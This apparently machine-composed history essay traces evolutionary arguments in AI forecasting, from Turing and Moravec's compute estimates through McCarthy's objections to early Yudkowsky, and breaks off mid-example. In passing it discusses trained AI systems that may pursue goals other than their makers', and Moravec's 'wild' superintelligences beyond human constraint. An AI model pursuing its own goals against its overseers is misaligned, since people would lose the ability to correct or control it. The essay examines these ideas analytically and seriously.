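# Evolutionary arguments in early AI forecasting and AI risk writing: their history from Moravec to the present

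## Natural selection and the two conclusions drawn from it about AI

Evolutionary arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) use the history of life as evidence about machines. For most of the history of computing, humans were the only example of general intelligence that anyone could study, and natural selection was the only process that had produced it. Writers who forecast AI or worried about it therefore kept returning to evolution, and they drew two quite different conclusions from it.

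The *feasibility argument* holds that because evolution produced intelligence, engineers can produce it too, and before long. Natural selection produced the human brain without planning or understanding, so people, who can plan, should manage something comparable in far less time. The roboticist Hans Moravec based forecasts on this reasoning from the 1970s on, and Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom later broke it into numbered premises.

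The *goals argument* is that an AI may not pursue what its training optimised for, just as humans do not pursue what evolution selected for. Over countless generations, natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, yet people use contraception and adopt strangers' children. If such a powerful process produced humans with goals of their own, a company that trains an AI intensively towards one target may end up with a system that pursues a different one.

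Both arguments rest on some biology that is easy to get slightly wrong.

### How natural selection works

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced natural selection in 1858. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* includes one of Darwin's examples, about wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, and the pups tend to inherit their long legs. The next generation contains a larger share of long-legged wolves, and after enough generations the whole population has long legs.

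In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. Philosophers have since found some problem cases. A population can meet all three conditions without changing, for instance when selection holds it at a stable mixture of types. The conditions therefore don't guarantee that a population will change, let alone that it will evolve large brains.

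*Understanding Natural Selection* (Gregory, 2009) separates evolution into two steps, only the first of which is random, though people often describe the whole process as pure chance. The first step is mutation, a copying error in DNA that occurs regardless of whether it would help its carrier. The second is the sorting of variants by their effects on survival and reproduction. This sorting is severe. An oyster may release 114 million eggs in a single spawn, but in a population of steady size each pair leaves, on average, only two offspring that go on to breed.

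Computer scientists would call natural selection a search, meaning a procedure that tries candidates and keeps those that do well by some measure. Writers on AI also use a broader term, *optimisation process*, for anything that steers towards a narrow set of outcomes, whether or not it has a mind. Natural selection and human design are both examples. Repeated rounds of selection can turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye, provided each small change improves on the last.

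That proviso is the main difference between natural selection and an engineer. Fitness, as Gregory stresses, means reproductive success relative to the alternatives here and now, and selection cannot spread a trait because it will be useful later. An engineer can take a machine apart and leave it that way for a month, but a lineage has to keep reproducing at every stage. The ancestors of any organism with a complicated organ must therefore have survived and reproduced with each earlier version of it.

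### Inclusive genetic fitness

To a first approximation, natural selection tends to increase an organism's number of offspring. A long life matters only if it leads to more young. But this doesn't explain why animals sometimes help others to their own detriment. Worker ants and bees rear the queen's larvae, and birds give warning cries that may draw a predator's attention.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton solved much of the puzzle by showing that a gene that makes its carrier help a relative can spread even if the carrier has fewer offspring as a result, because the relative may hold a copy of the same gene. *Inclusive genetic fitness* measures how well an organism's genes spread, counting copies carried by its relatives. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, calculated it by starting with the number of the organism's own adult offspring and removing the effects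 of help or harm from neighbours. He then added the organism's own effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by a coefficient of relatedness, which is one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings, one-eighth for cousins and zero for strangers.

Hamilton's rule follows from this. Write *r* for relatedness, *b* for the benefit to the relative and *c* for the cost to the helper, both in offspring. A gene for helping spreads if

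*rb* − *c* > 0.

A bird might give up one chick of its own (*c* = 1) to help a full sister. Each parent passes on half of its genes, so a given gene in one sister has an even chance of having a copy, by descent, in the other, and *r* = 0.5. If the help lets the sister raise three extra chicks, the sum is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5, and the gene spreads. With two extra chicks the sum is zero. With one it is −0.5, and the gene becomes rarer. Helping a full sibling therefore spreads the gene only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. A half-sibling must gain more than four times as much as the helper loses. Hamilton (1963) wrote in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior* that an animal acting on this principle would give its life to save more than two brothers, but not for fewer.

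*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested the rule on robots bred by artificial evolution. The rule predicted the outcome accurately throughout, although the robots' genes interacted in ways that usual applications of the rule assume away. Biologists still argue about the foundations of inclusive fitness theory. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch (2017) grants the critics that the most general version of the rule is close to a tautology. He also grants that inclusive fitness, as a property of one organism, makes sense only if the effects of different neighbours add up. Real populations probably never meet that condition exactly, but they come near it when selection is weak. The AI literature's recurring sentence "Evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness" is therefore only an approximation, though a good one.

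Hamilton wrote in his 1964 abstract that, under his model, each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The word "appears" matters more for AI than the algebra does. Birds don't calculate coefficients of relatedness. They act on habits and attachments, such as feeding whatever gapes in their own nest, which led to roughly the same behavior as the calculation would have in the places where their ancestors lived. The goals argument starts from this gap between what selection increased and what the animal wants.

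### Three searches compared

In natural selection, genomes vary through copying errors and through the reshuffling of genes when animals breed. Selection acts on the whole organism over its lifetime, and the organism's fitness is how well its genes spread through later generations. Nobody sets this standard. It is a by-product of which organisms happen to breed, and it shifts whenever the climate or the predators change. Darwin compared nature with a pigeon breeder, which helps explain how selection works but is misleading about goals, since a breeder has a particular bird in mind.

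An *evolutionary algorithm* is a computer search modelled on this process. It keeps a population of candidate designs and, in the standard definition that *PathWise* (2026) gives, repeatedly improves them through variation and selection. Here a person decides how candidates are scored, by writing a "fitness function" that gives each one a number. A current example is AlphaEvolve, which Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Its candidates are computer programs. A language model rewrites the better ones, a scoring program that the user typically supplies evaluates the results, and the high scorers become the parents of the next round. If the task is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without making a triangle or a four-sided loop, the score is the number of lines, less a penalty for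 each forbidden shape. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several, though it sometimes struggled when the score did not rise smoothly as candidates got better. A language model can also do the scoring, as in *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), where it judges the candidates and the top half become parents. But it judges them against a list of requirements drawn from the user's instruction, so a person still sets the standard.

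*Gradient descent*, the method that trains neural networks, usually has no population at all. What varies is the numerical settings, or weights, of a single network, of which a large language model has billions. What the method scores is the network's error on training examples: how little probability it gave, say, to the word that actually came next. Engineers choose both the error measure and the examples. Then, instead of trying out random changes, the computer works out by calculus how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

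new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the error.

With a single weight *w* and an error of (*w* − 3)², the slope at *w* = 0 is −6. A step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 0.6, and the error falls from 9 to 5.76. The next step moves *w* to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. In a model with many weights, backpropagation finds all the slopes at once, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) confirms that it remains the usual way to train language models.

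The last two methods are less distinct than this suggests. *Evolution strategies*, a family of evolutionary algorithms, require no calculus on the network, only the ability to run it and score the result. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the procedure, which makes many copies of a network, adds random noise to the weights of each, scores every copy, and shifts the original towards the noise that scored well. The average of the noise, weighted by score, is an estimate of the slope. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method to fine-tune every weight of language models with billions of weights. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that randomly mutating a network's weights and keeping or rejecting the mutations according to the error amounts, when the mutations are very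 small, to gradient descent plus random noise that averages out over many runs.

The fact that evolution uses mutation and training uses calculus is therefore a weak reason for refusing to compare the two. However, the proof does not extend to biology, because it concerns mutations made directly to a network's weights, whereas natural selection alters genes, which shape a brain that then does its own learning.

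### Why neither argument implies the other

The feasibility argument is about what a search can find, while the goals argument is about what goals the resulting system will have. Either argument can be refuted without refuting the other.

Evidence against the feasibility argument need not weaken the goals argument, or the reverse. If intelligence is extremely hard to evolve and Earth was luckier than most planets, the feasibility argument fails, and engineers might need centuries to build AI. People would still use contraception, though, and the AI might still have goals its makers never chose. If instead all humans cared only about inclusive genetic fitness, and were eager to donate to sperm and egg banks, the goals argument would lose its main evidence. The feasibility argument would be unaffected, because blind selection would still have produced an equally clever brain.

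The conclusion about feasibility depends on how much time, luck and trial and error evolution needed, while the conclusion about goals depends on how tightly an external score shapes the motives of whatever scores well.

The objection that engineers are unlike evolution also affects the two arguments differently. If anything, it strengthens the feasibility argument, because engineers have foresight and choose their own training objective, so they should be able to achieve sooner what a blind process achieved. It does weaken that argument where evolution had the advantage, in hundreds of millions of years and enormous populations. The objection has real force against the goals argument, because an engineer who dislikes the result can change the objective and train again, which natural selection never did. How much force it has depends on whether the engineer can tell that the result is bad,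 and choosing a training objective is still different from choosing the trained system's goals.

Many writers have held both views, and the combination is more alarming than either alone, because someone who accepts only the feasibility argument can still expect capable machines to be obedient, and someone who accepts only the goals argument has no particular reason to think the problem is urgent.

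### Turing's child machine

The earliest clear precedent is the British mathematician Alan Turing's essay *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), famous for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Towards the end, Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments that a machine would succeed, and turned to the practical problem of writing the program. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away.

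Turing wanted a quicker way, and proposed to program the mind of a child and then educate it. The first "child machine" could not be expected to be a good one, so the experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing saw this as a kind of evolution, in which the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

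Turing hoped that his version of evolution would be faster. "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages," he wrote, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also would not have to rely on random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. AlphaEvolve now works somewhat like this, with a language model in place of the experimenter. Its mutations are deliberate edits to a program, based on how the parent program works.

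This is only part of the feasibility argument. Turing used evolution as a standard of speed that an engineer could expect to beat, not as proof that thinking machines must be possible because evolution had produced brains. His optimism also depended on the hope that a child's brain at birth held "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would leave the experimenter little to rediscover. If evolution put a great deal of structure into the brain before birth, the search is correspondingly longer.

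Turing's essay does not make the goals argument, though it contains some of the ideas behind it. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and remarked that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside the pupil. He made this point to answer people who held that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do, and he showed no sign of finding the teacher's ignorance worrying.

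## Moravec's case that evolved brains show machine intelligence is within reach, 1976 to 2004

Turing thought an engineer could expect to work faster than evolution. A quarter of a century later Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, took evolution as evidence that the engineer would succeed. Moravec was programming a small cart to find its way around obstacles with a television camera, and the computer needed minutes to process each picture. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, written in May, Moravec (1976) argued that intelligence is easier to construct than people often assume, and that AI researchers had achieved so little because their computers were about a million times too weak.

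### Octopuses, crows and aeroplanes

Moravec begins the essay with the common ancestor of vertebrates and molluscs, something like a hydra, with two layers of cells and a primitive net of nerves. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and image-forming eyes separately from vertebrates, as their anatomy shows. An octopus's brain forms a ring around its gullet, and its optic nerve joins the back of the retina, so its eye has no blind spot. Yet octopuses solve problems that would be impressive for a mammal to solve. In a film Moravec described, an octopus found a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probed it and retreated several times, then wrapped three arms around the bowl and one around the cork and pulled.

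His second case was birds, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago. Crows can take in up to seven objects at a glance, where people manage three or four, and in some learning tests most birds beat all mammals except the higher primates. Mammals do this kind of learning with the cerebral cortex, while birds use forebrain regions that mammals lack. Biologists call the independent appearance of the same ability in separate lineages *convergent evolution*. The repeated appearance of intelligence suggests that it did not depend on a single freak accident.

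This is decent evidence that problem solving is not a fluke, but it is weaker at both ends of the scale. All of these lineages started with neurons, so they can't show that neurons are easy to evolve. And as Moravec acknowledged, no other species has developed a culture comparable to that of modern humans, so for the ability that AI researchers most wanted to copy he had a single example. (There is also the problem that only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to count the examples.)

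He then explained how a blind process could have managed it. The effort of finding the best arrangement of parts by trying every combination grows exponentially with the number of parts. Building in stages takes far less effort. Suppose a design has 30 parts and each can take two forms. Testing every combination takes about a billion trials. Perfecting six modules of five parts each takes 32 trials per module, or 192 in all, plus perhaps 64 more to settle how the modules fit together. The result is probably not the best possible design, but it can be reached in a practical number of trials. Evolution worked this way, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs, and it got from inanimate matter to a technological civilisation in two billion years. Engineers work this way too, and they can also predict, copy and talk to one another, which is why Moravec thought culture now develops new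 abilities orders of magnitude faster than genes do.

He concluded from this that several examples of intelligence, all designed under such constraints, "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared the situation with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, but early builders lacked an engine with enough power for its weight. Once they had one, even crude aircraft flew, builders learned aerodynamics from them, and within a few decades aeroplanes had far surpassed birds. On this view, AI researchers were trying to perfect their programs while their computers were still too weak to produce intelligence.

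The comparison with flight is a good one, but an existence proof shows only that something is possible, not when it will happen. People watched birds throughout human history, and for nearly all of that time nobody flew. The timing depended largely on the engine. Moravec's forecast of machine intelligence "in short order" therefore rested on his estimate of how much computing power a brain represents and how soon anyone could buy it.

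Two years later he revised the essay for a wider audience and generalized the principle. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) wrote that if a device is too difficult for human technology to design, biology should not contain it either, and that "conversely" designing an equal of anything that has evolved cannot be impossibly difficult. These two claims are logically equivalent. They rest on the idea that evolution and engineering are essentially the same kind of search, which makes it plausible that whatever one can reach, the other can reach eventually. The idea doesn't establish how long that would take. Moravec seems to have noticed this, because he changed "in short order" to "in a time span similar to that of other technological accomplishments".

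### A million times too slow

His estimate of the shortfall began with the eye, because biologists understood its wiring better than that of most of the brain. Nerve cells near the retina carry out simple operations on the whole image, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that does one such operation, so Moravec credited it with a thousand operations per image. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which he treated as a picture of a million points, and the eye handles about ten pictures a second:

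1,000 operations × 10 images = 10,000 million-pixel operations a second.

The standard computer in AI laboratories was the PDP-10, made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. It needed at least ten seconds to perform one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points, even with carefully hand-written code. A million-point picture is about 16 times as large, so it would take 160 seconds. The computer therefore managed 1/160 of an operation a second against the eye's 10,000, and

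10,000 ÷ (1/160) = 1,600,000.

A program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, so Moravec cut his estimate for the visual system by a factor of ten and rounded it down to "a mere 100,000" PDP-10s. The thousand operations is the least certain number here, because it assumes that the visual cortex is a stack of layers that each do as much computation as the retina, and he had no direct evidence for that.

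He checked the result a second way, using the whole brain. He assumed that it has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch on or off a thousand times a second, for a total of 40 trillion binary changes a second. By a comparable measure, the PDP-10 could make at most 8.5 million. The ratio is nearly five million, though he reported it as about a million. The difference matters little, because counting a neuron as one switch is already a very rough assumption.

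In 1976 about $1,000 would buy a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. The cost of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected microprocessors to speed this up, with a hundredfold fall in the next five years and the usual tenfold fall in the five after that. At that rate, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines by 1986, enough by his estimate to match a human. Prices did not fall nearly that fast. According to his own later history of the field, a typical mid-1980s workstation had about the power of a PDP-10 and cost $10,000, where the forecast implied about one dollar. The comparison is somewhat unfair to him, since a workstation came with a screen and other equipment that a bare processor lacks, but that equipment does not explain a ten-thousandfold difference.

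### McCarthy's comments

John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence, was Moravec's adviser. Within about two weeks he had typed a page of objections, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He opened by doubting the conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that the current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the existing computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

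If the missing ingredient is an idea, no amount of speed is enough without it, and a PDP-10 might be enough once someone finds it. The animal examples don't settle the matter, because an octopus shows that some arrangement of matter solves the fishbowl problem but not what that arrangement is. McCarthy's first objection therefore seriously weakens the case for building intelligence "in short order". It doesn't affect the weaker claim that intelligence can be built, which McCarthy accepted, writing that he agreed with the general optimism.

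Another of McCarthy's criticisms counts only against copying the brain's methods, not against the claim that machine intelligence is feasible. Moravec had remarked that nearly all animals use networks of neurons, and McCarthy took this as an argument that machines should use them too. He called it fallacious, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". For example, an engineer can build a wheel and axle that no lineage could reach by small useful steps. The feasibility argument depends on the reverse, that design can reach whatever evolution can, and it gets stronger if designers have more options than evolution had. McCarthy added that he might have misread the passage.

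McCarthy's best objection was to Moravec's claim that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems", and that only slow machines made them impractical. McCarthy called this false and proposed a test. If human vision applies a thousand operations to each picture, and a PDP-10 takes 160 seconds per operation, then a PDP-10 can process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. The newer KL-10 would take about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a brute force solution to vision, he could demonstrate it on a single photograph.

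Neither Moravec nor anyone else could demonstrate such a program, even running slowly. A slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, given enough memory and time, so the lack of even a slow demonstration meant that the program did not exist. The 1978 version of the essay kept the sentence about brute force solutions, but it added a better argument in a passage about the cart. Moravec explained that he could often judge a change to his program only after it had processed tens of images, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, turning a typical run into days or weeks. On this account, researchers need speed to discover the program, because discovery takes many trials.

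This version of the argument survives McCarthy's comments. It is also more evolutionary than the original, since it makes progress depend on how many variants researchers can test. But it no longer gives a date for machine intelligence, because even if we knew when a million PDP-10s would be affordable, we wouldn't know how many experiments remained to be run on them.

### Thirty years of forecasts

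Moravec kept refining the estimate for most of his career. He next set it out in full in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he expected machines to equal humans within forty years, in perception and movement as well as reasoning. He put the necessary computing at ten trillion operations a second or more. If the trend in prices held, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

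A decade later he worked through the brain estimate again in a form that others could check. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina alone. It reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection. So matching the retina takes

1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second,

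or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second, the measure he used for computer speed). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which brings the total to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

This method is better than counting switches because it compares the work that nerve tissue and computers do. The result still depends on how the estimate is scaled from the retina to the whole brain. In comments published alongside the paper, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg noted that the retina is a thin, highly optimised and rather uniform sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He counted signals passing between small columns of cortical cells and estimated 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that volume is the right basis for scaling because the biological burden of nerve tissue depends on its volume, and that the retina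 might be either more or less efficient than the rest of the brain.

Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of a thirtieth, and took the near-equal match as support for the estimate. But this is a weak test, because he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If his brain estimate had been ten times larger, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

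In 2004 he looked back at how his numbers had changed. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave this history:

| Period | Brain, operations a second | Basis | Hardware he expected, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10¹² | Switching in the brain compared with switching in circuits | A million linked processors, in about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | The same | A supercomputer-class machine in about 20 years, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
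| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | The retina's 10⁹, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | The retina's 10⁹, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

In 2004 Moravec recalled having had in mind an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. In the 1976 essay he asked for only a million dollars, so his recollection makes the forecast in the first row look better than it was.

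Moravec's dates for the hardware also differ from his dates for intelligence itself. In 1978 he supposed that thinking machines would begin to appear within ten years and would cost no more than a pocket calculator 15 years after that. In the exchange over the 1998 paper, he spoke of working patiently "towards AI around 2020". Yet in *Robot* (1999) he put human-level machines at 2040 and superior ones at 2050. In *Rise of the Robots*, published the same year, he predicted that machines running 100 trillion instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Readers still disagree about which of these dates to judge him by, as they did when the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the forecasts in 2021.

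### Why AI had stalled, and what ten million times faster meant

Moravec attributed his missed first deadline to the computers available for AI research. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but those running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because spending on each machine fell as fast as the price of computing. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, traced the decline from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. By his scale, AI research had spent three decades using machines with the brainpower of an insect. After 1990 the power available to each project doubled every year, and programs began to read text, transcribe speech and drive across country.

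In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned whether progress in chess, vision and speech recognition, which had kept pace with hardware, showed that the rest of AI would do the same. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by computing power, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. The trend might not hold for those problems. Hanson also noted the awkward implication that, if each researcher's computing power sets the pace, a government could speed up AI by firing nearly all AI researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

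Moravec built a small model to explore the second point. He assumed that 1,000 researchers had 100-MIPS machines, that computer prices halved every year, and that full AI needed 100 million MIPS. Under these assumptions, full AI arrives in year 20. If all but ten researchers were fired and each of those ten had a machine costing $10 million a year, the hardware would be ready in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model was therefore incomplete, since it also needed to include the number of trials and the cost of each.

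A few days earlier, Moravec had written that evolution produced intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", failures included, and he took this to suggest that a feasible amount of engineering would be enough. He did not explain how he reached the number, and it is less encouraging than he suggested. A million computers each running one trial a second would need about 30,000 years to complete that many. His argument therefore depends on engineers skipping nearly all of evolution's trials. He thought they could, because technology had already made much of the same progress and because they could cheat "by occasionally peeking at the biological answers".

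Moravec also thought robots could follow evolution's route to intelligence. Moravec (2000) pointed out in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that natural intelligence had grown in small steps, without a grand theory, through a chain of animals that each survived. Robots could develop the same way if each generation made enough money to fund the next. Reliable industrial vehicles would pay for vacuum cleaners, which would pay for household robots with arms, and so on through machines with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. The market would take the place of natural selection. Earlier failures fit this scheme reasonably well. In 1980 Moravec's cart had taken five hours to cover 30 metres, about the pace of a slug, and by 2000 a computer a thousand times faster could build detailed three-dimensional maps as a robot moved.

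The same article contains his best-known comparison of the two processes. It matches the largest nervous systems of each geological period with the memory of common large computers:

| Size | Nervous systems (neurons) | Computer memories (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | 570 million years ago, wormlike animals | 1940 |
| 100,000 | 470 million years ago, first vertebrates | 1955 |
| A few million | 370 million years ago, amphibians | 1965 |
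| Several billion | Soon after 65 million years ago, early primates | 1995 |
| 100 billion | Today, humans | Expected by 2005 |

Computers thus covered in 65 years what nervous systems had covered in 570 million, which is about nine million times faster. Moravec rounded this to ten million and wrote that "we seem to be re-evolving mind (in a fashion)". The rate holds even if a bit is not equal to a neuron, since a different conversion would shift the dates without changing the speed. But it measures only storage. Many laptops now hold more than a hundred billion bits (12.5 gigabytes), and a laptop without software has no mind. The comparison therefore has the same weakness that McCarthy had found in 1976.

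### The forecasts against 2026

Moravec's first hardware forecast failed, but his later ones have held up well. His 1988 book put the human brain at ten trillion operations a second and forecast that a $10 million machine would reach that speed by 2010. Virginia Tech reached it in 2004 by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. No humanlike machine resulted. By then Moravec had raised his requirement tenfold, and he noted that nobody was offering such machines to roboticists. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming computers, reached the higher figure in 2025, with a list price of $1,999 and a peak speed of about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Peak speed overstates a chip's performance relative to the benchmarks behind Moravec's MIPS, and the price doesn't include the rest of the computer. Even so, the card comes close to his 1990s forecast that a $1,000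 machine would reach this speed in 2030.

AI abilities have also arrived roughly when Moravec expected, but in a different order. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, predicted that robots with the brainpower of a primate would appear between 2020 and 2030 and would rehearse tasks in an internal simulation before trying them. Simpler universal robots would by then be at work everywhere, perhaps as the largest industry on earth. Robots that understood language and reasoned like people would follow between 2030 and 2040. Language and reasoning came first instead, and universal robots have not become the largest industry on earth. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists some of the milestones in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026): AI passing the bar exam in March 2023, reaching a silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later,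 and co-authoring new mathematical proofs in 2025.

Moravec could have predicted this order from his own arguments. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) explained that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting sight and movement, whereas abstract reasoning was perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and people were not very good at it. Reasoning should therefore be easier to automate. In 1998 he pictured human abilities as a landscape under a rising flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. But he believed that programs needed a robot's experience of the physical world before their symbols could mean anything, so he expected general reasoning to come only after such robots. Language models developed it first, learning mainly from text.

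Moravec came closer on how machines would learn. In his 1998 paper, he predicted that large computers "at the factory" would process training examples under human supervision and condense the results into settings for many smaller machines to copy. Companies now produce language models in much this way. But his comparison of brain and computer left out the computers needed for training, which are much larger than one that can run the trained mind at full speed. Leading models train on many thousands of chips at once.

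Samuel Albanie, who works on testing AI systems and previously did computer vision research at Oxford, wrote admiringly about the 1976 essay at the end of 2025. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) described spending months on carefully designed vision systems, only for a simpler one that used far more computing to beat them in early 2021. He then discovered that Moravec's essay had set out what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything" half a century earlier. The piece retells the octopus story, but its main evidence is the performance of AI itself. One measure it cites is the length of software task, in human working time, that the best model completes half the time. That length rose from about five minutes in early 2024 to nearly five hours in late 2025, and has risen further since.

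The essay is dated 30 December 2025. *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post of 8 January, reprinted part of it and added a short objection that computing power is necessary but not sufficient and that language models are a limited architecture. McCarthy wrote something similar in 1976. Both he and Moravec have turned out to be partly wrong. Nobody has obtained human-level intelligence from a computer of that era, and the great increase in power did come first, as Moravec predicted. But power alone did not make the Macintoshes of 2004 intelligent. Progress also required training methods that could turn more computing into more ability, which Moravec's calculations left out.

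### Machines as descendants

Moravec also used Darwinian reasoning to predict what would happen to people once such machines existed. "Regardless of how benevolent these machines are made, homo sapiens will simply be outclassed," he wrote in 1978. He argued that even machines only as clever as humans would have large advantages, because they would cost less to make and maintain, could operate in space without air or gravity, and could redesign their own hardware and software.

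The argument is that societies compete, and those that expand fastest eventually dominate. The first settlements in space would contain both people and machines, but the people would need expensive living quarters and contribute less each year, until they became a "parasitic drag". Settlements with more machines per person would therefore outgrow the others. As this continues, the ratio of people to machines approaches zero, and a descendant of human culture, though not of human genes, "inherits the universe".

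In this scenario, humans would dwindle to insignificance even if every machine were loyal and kind, much as hand weavers can lose their living to a mill whose owner wishes them well. Selection here acts on whole societies and favours growth, whereas the goals argument is about individual machines. Giving each machine exactly the aims its makers intended would not stop the process Moravec described.

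Moravec welcomed this prospect. Everyone dies anyway, he argued, and people can hope to live on only through their children and their culture. The machines could preserve everything humans value, including the information in human minds and genes, and could even rebuild a human community if needed. He thought a civilisation that held back would eventually face a virus, an asteroid or a less cautious rival. For people who still wanted to take part, he described a robot surgeon that replaces the brain with an equivalent program, one small clump of neurons at a time, while the patient stays awake and checks the result.

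Moravec kept the idea in his later writing but put it in softer terms. In a 1991 essay he called intelligent machines "the children of our minds", which would learn human skills, share human goals and be shaped by human values. He also predicted that robots would slowly develop purposes of their own as they made more decisions for themselves, and he seems to have regarded this as growing up. By 2000 he was distinguishing "tame" superintelligences, which people might induce to look after them in retirement, from "wild" ones beyond human constraints. He thought the future belonged to the wild ones. He added that the tame kind would need advance planning and diligent maintenance, and that it was time to pay attention. But he did not ask whether a process meant to produce tame machines might produce wild ones by mistake.

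*Mind Children* already contained the material for that question. Passages from the book collected by the online library organism.earth describe human DNA as about to find itself "out of a job", and natural selection as a process that learns from the past but cannot see the future. In Moravec's account, selection had accidentally produced creatures able to choose their own goals. He sided with the mind, and urged these creatures to use their freedom to improve their vision further, even if their genes got left behind. Natural selection had been increasing genetic fitness for billions of years, and by that measure a man who looks forward to a universe without human genes is the result of an optimisation that went badly wrong.

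## Yudkowsky's first uses of evolution, 2001 to 2006

Moravec was content to let machines develop their own purposes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wanted people to design those purposes before any very capable machine existed. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and don't harm them, even after becoming far more intelligent than people are. In one long chapter, he used evolution to argue that people's usual fears about AI are misplaced. By 2006 he was using much the same biology to explain how AI could cause a catastrophe.

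### The machine that adds up to 67

In 1992 the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides summed up the difference between what selection increased and what an animal wants, in a sentence Yudkowsky quotes: "Individual organisms are best viewed as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers." A fitness-maximiser would work out, in each new situation, which action would best spread its genes. An adaptation-executer acts on habits and desires that spread its ancestors' genes, even when those habits and desires no longer spread genes.

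Yudkowsky illustrates the difference by imagining a universe of numbers, where a small adding machine moves from number to number and adds something to each. An observer sees it add 5 to 62, then 4 to 63, then 2 to 65. The result is 67 every time, so the observer concludes that 67 is the machine's goal and predicts that it will add 3 to 64.

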